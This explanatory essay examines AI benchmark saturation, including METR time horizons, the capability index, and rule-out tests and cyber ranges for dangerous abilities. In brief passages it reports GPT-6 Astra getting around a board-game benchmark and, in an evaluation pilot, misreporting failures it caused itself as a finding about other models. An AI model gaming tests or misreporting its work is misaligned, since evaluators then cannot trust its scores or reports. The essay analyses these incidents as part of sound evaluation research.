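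The index also doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues take the best observed score as the ceiling, so the second condition is always met. Five models scoring between 28% and 30% on the same 500 questions would get an index of 0.98.

The study drew its benchmarks from 61 reports that major AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published between January 2022 and November 2025, and added widely cited benchmarks and some to fill gaps. The final set had 60 text-only benchmarks, between 1 and 114 months old. Twenty-three researchers recorded details of each, and the analysis covers 14 properties related to saturation, including the benchmarks' age, size, answer format and how their creators collected the questions.

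By the index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. The share among all benchmarks ever in wide use may be higher. The study left out benchmarks without up-to-date results, and developers have little reason to keep testing models on a benchmark that no longer shows differences between them.

The findings on the causes are weaker than the summary of the paper suggests:

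| Property | Finding | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 43% of benchmarks under two years old had saturated, and 55% of those over five | The trend is not statistically significant by itself |
| Hidden test data | No meaningful difference from public data | Only 4 of the 60 kept their data private |
| Expert curation | Less saturation than other benchmarks of similar age | The groups differ in age, which is hard to remove completely |
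| Number of questions | Larger tests saturate less | n is part of the index, so some of this is arithmetic |

In a model that combined the properties, age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Still, more than two in five of the youngest benchmarks had already saturated, so being new offers little protection. The study included only four private benchmarks, so one more or one fewer saturated would change their share by 25 percentage points. That sample is too small to rule out that hiding the questions helps. The study also doesn't show that hiding them fails to prevent leaks, since a benchmark can saturate without any leaks if it is too easy.

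English-only benchmarks had saturated more often than multilingual ones, but the English-only benchmarks were 16 months older on average. Akhtar and colleagues found no clear difference in saturation between multiple-choice and open-ended tests. They name ARC-AGI as an expert-made benchmark that had lasted well. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in that series.

### FrontierMath

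FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, shows how quickly models can reach the top of a test's range. The scores below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* and Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Time | Best score | Ability above difficulty (logits) |
|---|---|---|
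| Before OpenAI's model o3 | 2% | −3.9 |
| After o3 | 24% | −1.2 |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% | −0.4 |
| September 2026 | 94% | 2.8 |

The 53-point rise in 2026 corresponds to about 3.1 logits, slightly less than the 3.5 logits for the earlier 39-point rise. On a logistic curve, fairly steady progress produces a flat start and a steep middle.

In August 2025 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, joined a forecasting panel and predicted that models would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but models passed 32% within months and came close to 97% more than three years early.

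The test's ceiling did not cause this error. When Todd made his forecast, most of FrontierMath's range was still unused, and scores kept rising as AI improved. He explains that AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and that he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underrated small gains at low scores, where a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. The two gains are also similar on a logistic scale, at 0.71 and 0.81 logits. Progress produces smaller point gains near a test's floor, as it does near its ceiling, so extrapolating in points from low scores underestimates later gains.

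Epoch AI's review reports that other forecasters' median prediction for the same benchmark at the end of 2025 was 40%, less than a percentage point from the result. Todd's forecast, like the official expectation of a magnitude 7 to 8 earthquake off north-eastern Japan, was too low before any instrument had reached its limit.

Saturation became a problem only once models scored well above 90%. Latent Space reports an unrounded score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest level, so no later model can beat it there by more than 2.4 points.

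By then the best evidence of progress came from research. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with million-dollar prizes, in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had given a 7% chance of a Millennium problem being solved by the end of 2027. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new ideas. FrontierMath could not have shown whether that gap existed, because all its problems have known answers.

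Epoch AI has since built FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of unsolved research problems, which it discusses in *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. Models cannot have memorised the solutions, because nobody has found them. The list of problems is finite, though, so the benchmark still has a maximum score.

### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Seismologists escaped the ceiling of the older magnitudes by measuring longer waves. Epoch AI's answer is to join many benchmarks, easy and hard, so that some of them are always in the middle of their range. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does this with the method of Ho and colleagues. A model m with capability C is expected to score

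score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

on a benchmark with difficulty D. The slope α is low if the benchmark's tasks vary widely in difficulty. A computer looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once.

Models that have taken more than one test link those tests on a common scale. Suppose both slopes are 1, and model A scores 90% on an easy test and 20% on a hard one. A is then 2.20 above the easy test and 1.39 below the hard one, so the tests are 3.58 apart. Model B has taken only the hard test and scores 60%, which puts it 0.41 above that test and 3.99 above the easy one. B would score about 98% on the easy test, where it might be hard to distinguish from a much better model.

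Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place the models on a single scale. Only differences on this scale have meaning, so they set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The fit placed OpenAI's GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, which imply WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. Another gain of the same size would add only four points to the WinoGrande score, and the next would add less than two. On the single scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 a year in a roughly straight line, although the fit did not use dates.

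Epoch AI publishes the index with larger numbers. On 23 October 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared the lead at 169. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, above the earlier trend. Scores on the index were still rising after FrontierMath scores had nearly stopped rising.

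Like moment magnitude, the joined scale has no ceiling of its own, but it depends on tests whose scores can reach the top. If the best model scores close to 100% on every test, a large change in its C hardly changes the predicted scores, so the data can't show where C lies. The fit also penalizes large values, which keeps the estimate finite. For such a model, the estimate would presumably depend partly on this penalty and be too low as a result.

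Adding harder benchmarks fixes saturation only after models begin to do well on them. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests, because most models score near zero on them, where the curve is flat. A new test's position on the scale is therefore uncertain at first, and it sits at the hard end, where accuracy matters most.

A single overall score also hides differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Lee's overall score for GPT-6 Astra is 166, three points lower than the October figure, perhaps because Epoch AI had added results since then. That difference is as large as the gaps between several leading models.

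### Do high scores overstate ability?

The main objection to reading saturated scores as underestimates is that models may be less capable than their scores suggest. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models specifically for the tests. Questions can also leak into training data. Akhtar and colleagues found documented faults, such as leaks, wrong answers and ambiguous questions, in 40 of their 60 benchmarks. Models can also find ways around a test. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra did this with one of Epoch AI's board-game benchmarks.

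The size of the error from a leak depends on the score. The table shows how well a model that gets every leaked question right would do on fresh questions, and how far its published score overstates its ability.

| Published score | Share of questions leaked | Success on fresh questions | Overstatement (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 12.5% | 1.10 |
| 60% | 20% | 50% | 0.41 |
| 97% | 20% | 96% | 0.23 |
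| 97% | 50% | 94% | 0.72 |
| 97% | 90% | 70% | 2.63 |

A moderate leak of test questions distorts low scores most. A model can't reach 97% through leaks alone unless nearly the whole test has leaked, which is possible for an old public benchmark but less likely for one whose owners keep the questions private.

The larger problem is probably benchmark tasks that are unlike real work. In 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help. Graders checked the results against the standards for employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

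Every piece of work at that level would have gone back for revision. Hong and colleagues add that the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A multiple-choice test would be very unlikely to reveal this mistake.

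Hong repeated the exercise with newer models in November 2026 and described the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Again, none met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on the capability index, but on the work tasks Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, a gap of about 0.9 logits by the logistic formula.

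The index had just risen by five points, so it was still separating models, and saturation probably didn't cause the tie. More likely, the index averages over abilities that the two models have in different proportions, and the work tasks call for a different mix. Luck may also have contributed, since the sample was only a dozen or so tasks with one attempt each.

If the tasks and marking have stayed much the same since October, a gain on benchmarks went along with better work for Anthropic's model but not for OpenAI's. Anthropic's model went from 65% to about 82% between versions while its index rose from 166 to 174. OpenAI's model stayed at 65% while its index rose by about five points.

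### Hidden progress and inflated scores

People can underestimate a model at one task and overestimate it at another. GPT-6 Astra's 98% on the hardest FrontierMath problems is a lower bound on its ability to solve problems of that kind, but it sets no bound on its ability to design an experiment. People who treat this score as a measure of general ability may therefore miss progress in mathematics and expect too much of the model at office work.

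Harder tasks of the same kind can reveal what a ceiling has hidden, which is sometimes a weakness. Mantell and Stewart describe a benchmark based on the strategy video game Slay the Spire. GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of games at the base difficulty. At the highest difficulty it wins 17%, while the best human players win an estimated 85%. The base difficulty could not have distinguished Astra from those players.

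New tasks of similar difficulty can reveal whether test material leaked into a model's training data. The game is almost ten years old and models have learned a great deal about it, so Epoch AI also tried the 2026 sequel. Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's highest difficulty. That setting is easier than the original's, so the check is imperfect, but prior knowledge evidently didn't account for all of the original result.

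Real work needs its own test, and how graders report the results affects whether improvement is visible. If Epoch AI had asked only whether a model's work was good enough to use unaided, the answer in November would have been no for every task, and Claude Fable 5.2's improvement would not have shown up. Counting the requirements a model meets allows scores between complete failure and complete success.

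That range also has an upper limit. By October, Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch AI dropped the task from the test and began to automate part of that work. Dropping tasks that a model can already do keeps a test difficult but lowers the model's average score. A model that scores 100% on one task and 62% on ten others averages about 65%. Without the first task, it averages 62%, even though its work is just as good.

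## AI time horizons and danger tests at the limit of their range

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Task length has no maximum, so this measure could keep rising after ordinary benchmarks have saturated. But METR has to test models on a fixed set of tasks, and none of those it used in early 2026 would take a person more than 30 hours. The set was already "nearly saturated", according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Tests for dangerous abilities have the same problem, and AI developers have had to choose safeguards for models that the tests could no longer show to be safe.

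### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take for tasks that the model completes half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

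1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of two and eight hours give four hours. Where it has no reliable times, it estimates the length.
2. The model attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
3. A computer fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's success rate from the logarithm of the task's length.
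4. The time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the curve. With t as the task length, h as the time horizon and β as the steepness of the curve, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

This is the curve used in item response theory, with the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty. METR also reports an 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over an hour.

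The people METR hires have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they don't know the project in advance, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. A model's odds of success also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR therefore needs more tasks, because running the same ones more often would add little precision.

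Human working time is an imperfect measure of how difficult a task is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's 228 tasks and finds that working time predicts difficulty well overall, but that the relation has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

### Estimates near the end of the task suite

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is METR's from March, and *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives the interval.

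| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Top of interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | 4.3 |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 12.5 |

The upper limit for Opus 4.6 is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* counts 19 tasks longer than eight hours and reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The counts of 31 and 19 could differ because some tasks are exactly eight hours long.

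A simple example shows how quickly the estimate becomes unreliable. Suppose a model completes 95% of one-hour tasks, and the longest tasks in the suite take 16 hours. A logistic curve through the success rates at these two lengths gives the following horizons.

| Success rate on 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 60% | 25 hours |
| 70% | 49 hours |
| 80% | 189 hours |
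| 90% | about 55,600 hours |

If the suite has ten 16-hour tasks, one more success raises the estimated time horizon from 49 to 189 hours. At a success rate of 90%, the estimate is about 28 years of full-time work, which is not credible. At 95%, the curve is flat and never crosses 50%, so it gives no estimate.

Better performance on short tasks can lower the horizon. If a model completes 70% of the 16-hour tasks and its success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 95% to 99%, the curve becomes steeper and the horizon falls from 49 to 30 hours. When METR counted every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the model's estimated horizon dropped from 12 to 9 hours.

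A dosimeter at its ceiling keeps giving the same low value, but a time horizon near the end of the suite can also come out much too high. Most of the reasonable alternatives METR tried reduced the figure for Opus 4.6:

- Other curves gave values up to 35% lower.
- Using only the private tasks gave 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on five public ones about optimising AI research code. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.
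- Allowing for errors in the estimated task lengths would lower the figure by perhaps 25 to 40%. The tasks with the longest estimates probably include many whose lengths METR overestimated.

Another adjustment has the opposite effect. METR averages only the times of people who finished a task, which leaves out those who gave up. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that including the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, but also found that the time in which the best horizon doubles changed by less than 10% under every variation. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. METR's data therefore provide better evidence of the speed of progress than of the ability of any one recent model.

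Adding long tasks reduces the upper uncertainty in time-horizon estimates. For Opus 4.5, the top of the interval was 4.4 times the estimate with the old suite and 2.3 times with the enlarged one. But models improved faster than METR could add tasks. On 8 May 2026, METR published a horizon for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

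METR's November update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models including GPT-6 Astra could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. The full title of METR's own presentation, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

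Even a wide estimate can show that a forecast was too low. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* applies a similar method to problems that a model has to answer without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the suite's 37 benchmarks, so the estimate is only a range of eight minutes to an hour. The researchers' earlier median forecast was that such horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028, but even the bottom of Astra's range was above that in 2026.

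### What a rule-out test can show

Developers test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a biological weapon or breaking into a well-protected network. Many of these are rule-out tests, which use a task that any model with the dangerous ability should be able to complete. A model that fails probably lacks the ability, but one that succeeds may have it or may fall far short of it, because the real task is harder than the test.

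Suppose the developer thinks a new model has a 10% chance of having the ability, and that a model with the ability would pass the test 98% of the time. How much the test result changes that 10% depends on how often models without the ability pass.

| Models without the ability that pass | Chance of the ability after a failure | Chance after a success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 52% |
| 95% | 4% | 10% |

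The first row describes a test that still works. In the second row, the test has saturated because nearly every current model passes it, so a pass leaves the developer with the same 10% as before. A failure would still be informative, but few models fail.

A failure is reassuring only if the testers gave the model a fair chance. If poor tools or a tight text budget would make 30% of dangerous models fail, the 0.2% in the first row becomes 3.6%. METR therefore tries different tools before an evaluation and checks afterwards that the model had enough text budget to finish.

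### Replacements for saturated tests

METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tested Claude Mythos 5, then unreleased, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The tasks were meant to give a quick upper limit on what the model could do, but they didn't. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before in METR's tests. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the trend from earlier models, a little information from Anthropic and the kinds of mistakes Mythos 5 made. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task.

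By September METR depended even more on the developer. METR (2026) based its main conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 on one demanding task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It concluded that the model was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results but was unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. An interview has no maximum score to reach, but its findings depend on what the developer's staff believe and choose to disclose.

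People also judge their own gains from AI poorly. In a survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent thought AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR gave reasons to doubt that the effect was so large. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic staff estimated their own speed-up from internal models at a factor of about 12.

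An experiment can measure the gain directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight working hours to make a training script run faster, each randomly assigned to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The score is the script's running time, so it can keep improving until the script is nearly as fast as possible. The pilot covered only one task, and because it compared two models with each other, it doesn't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

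METR's November update also includes tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful. Tasks like this leave plenty of room for scores to rise, but scoring them takes experts' time and depends on opinion.

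OpenAI rebuilt the cybersecurity test ExploitBench with software flaws from the previous three months because the original had saturated. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100% on the original, scored 39% on the new version and 42.4% on another test, ExploitGym. Astra may have scored lower on the rebuilt test because recent flaws are harder to exploit, or because it had learned about the older ones in training. Either way, the rebuilt test can still distinguish Astra from a better model.

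The security company Irregular tested Astra independently and also found that it reached the maximum on some scales but not others. Astra averaged 100% on Irregular's simulated network attack challenges, up from 94% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. It scored 52% on evading detection, against 51% for Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

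### The UK's simulated company networks

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, builds simulated computer networks, which it calls cyber ranges, for models to attack. A model has to complete a long chain of steps without human help, so a range is closer to a real intrusion than a set of separate puzzles is.

In April 2026 an early version of Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over The Last Ones, the institute's small company network, which has weak defences and takes 32 steps to compromise. The table's figures for that network and for Cooling Tower, an industrial control system, come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The figures for Zero Energy, the hardest network, come from the institute's December 2026 report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

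| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

gentic.news gives GPT-5.5 two successes instead of three, perhaps from an earlier round of tests. With ten runs the difference hardly matters. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65%, so even the improvement from three to six could be luck. The change on Zero Energy, from no successes to success in every completed run, is much clearer.

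Zero Energy was easier than a real attack would be. The network was hardened and the institute had not planted a way in, but no defenders were watching, whereas someone at a real company might notice the intrusion and cut it off. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. The effect of this error is the hardest to correct for, because only repeating the test without it would show how often the models would have succeeded. Counting only completed runs may also raise the success rate, if some of the unfinished runs stopped because the model was stuck.

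The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, and what an attacker could do after stealing it or getting around its refusals. But the results overstate what an ordinary user could do with the public version as long as the safeguards hold.

The ceiling biases the result the other way, because when a model succeeds in every run, the test can't measure how much harder a network the model could have beaten. The institute can still compare such models by cost, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

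Favourable conditions strengthen a rule-out test. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access and still failed, its failure is better evidence of a limit than a failure under realistic conditions would be. The two Astra models' success under these conditions is weaker evidence that they could break into a well-defended company. Their success also seems to conflict with Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra did not beat fully hardened targets. Irregular's targets may have been harder, or the extra access may explain the success on Zero Energy.

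OpenAI had taken a precautionary view before these results, writing in August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" a Critical level of cyber ability in the coming Astra model. Under its safety policy, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when a person gives it only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model then refused 91.5% of the forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The British institute said in December that its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

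### Claude Opus 4: stricter safeguards without a clear result

Anthropic had made a similar decision in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets levels of protection according to a model's dangerous abilities. Under the level then in use, ASL-2, the company trained models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and guarded against opportunistic theft of the model. The next level, ASL-3, requires defences against sophisticated attackers other than governments.

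Anthropic explained that its policy requires the higher safety level if a model has reached the threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. The company must therefore show that a model is far enough below the threshold before using the lower level. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 while stating that it didn't know whether the model needed that level.

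According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic began putting the standard in place early because it expected near-future models to have a growing chance of meeting the threshold, although its latest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need it. Without that work, Anthropic would have had to respond to an unclear test result by either delaying Opus 4 or releasing it with weaker protection.

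Anthropic called its decision to release Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards "precautionary and provisional". In a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one reader asked what difference there was between a model that had reached ASL-3 and a model that the company treated as if it had. The safeguards were the same, but treating a model as if it had reached ASL-3 meant only that the tests had not settled whether it had. Someone who cites the release as evidence that Opus 4 could help build a weapon makes the off-scale mistake in reverse, by treating a capability that the tests had not ruled out as one they had demonstrated.

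### Accelerated AI progress: expected, not observed

The policy also has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI development. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets this threshold when it sees or expects its models' overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, the company warned in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

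On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on months of access to internal data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's central estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this. The assessment states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other developers move faster.

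Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She also estimated how much AI must be speeding up the researchers. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better software, so doubling the overall pace requires software progress to be perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If computing power and labour matter equally, software progress grows as the square root of labour, so that speedup takes four to nine times the labour. She raised this to about ten because new ideas become harder to find. Her figure is close to the staff's own estimate of 12, but both depend on a good deal of guesswork.

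On 10 November Anthropic amended its filing and said that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on the models and rate of progress it expected, not on what it had observed from current models. Under the policy, either basis is enough.

The basis mattered partly because METR's interval runs from 1.3 to 3, which puts the threshold, a factor of two, almost exactly in the middle. METR's measurement alone therefore gives roughly even odds that Anthropic had crossed it. The baseline adds to the doubt, because if AI was already speeding up research before October 2025, the older rate was too high for a fair comparison and the true factor is larger than two. When progress is close to the threshold and still accelerating, a claim that Anthropic expects to cross it is easier to defend than a claim that it already has.

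### For and against acting on a lower bound

The main argument for acting is that leaving a dangerous model without stricter safeguards could do more harm than adding them to a safe one. In the rule-out example, suppose that stricter safeguards would prevent all the harm the model could do. If the model fails a working test, the chance that it has the dangerous ability is about 0.25%, so the safeguards are worth having if the harm would be more than 400 times their cost. If it succeeds on a saturated test, the chance is still 10%, so harm of more than ten times their cost is enough to justify them, even though the developer doesn't know that the model is dangerous.

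Safeguards take months to build, and nobody can recall a stolen model. Eight months separated the first success on the British institute's small network from the report of consistent success on its hardest one. A developer that waits for a test to prove a model dangerous may get that proof only after releasing it. For the same reason, Japan's tsunami forecasters assume the largest possible earthquake when they doubt a magnitude estimate.

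Critics can reply that a high test score is often a poor guide to practical ability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of METR's 80% horizon, extrapolated from Epoch AI's capability index, with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report from their internal work. The extrapolations were 33 and 41 times as long. The gap is mainly evidence against extending the scale beyond the tasks METR has measured, and real work is less tidy than those tasks. But it suggests that "could not rule out" will often describe models that are far from posing the danger. Hong's finding that no leading model met Epoch AI's standard for employees supports this.

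A more serious problem is that a saturated test can't show when a precaution based on it should end. Every later model will also pass, so the developer's estimate of the danger stays where it was before the test. The 10% in the example was only an assumption. If the developer had started from 0.1%, a pass would have left the estimate at 0.1%, and the same reasoning would have justified doing nothing. The only solution is to use tests hard enough that some current models fail them.

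Thresholds based on expectation are also difficult to check from outside. A company selling shares has a legal reason to disclose risks early and a commercial reason to suggest that its technology is advancing fast. Both could have encouraged Anthropic to declare the threshold met, although METR's estimate alone makes the declaration reasonable. It would be harder to notice if a developer wrongly expected slower progress and said nothing, because outsiders would have no test score to compare with its expectation. In this case, most of the internal evidence is also redacted.
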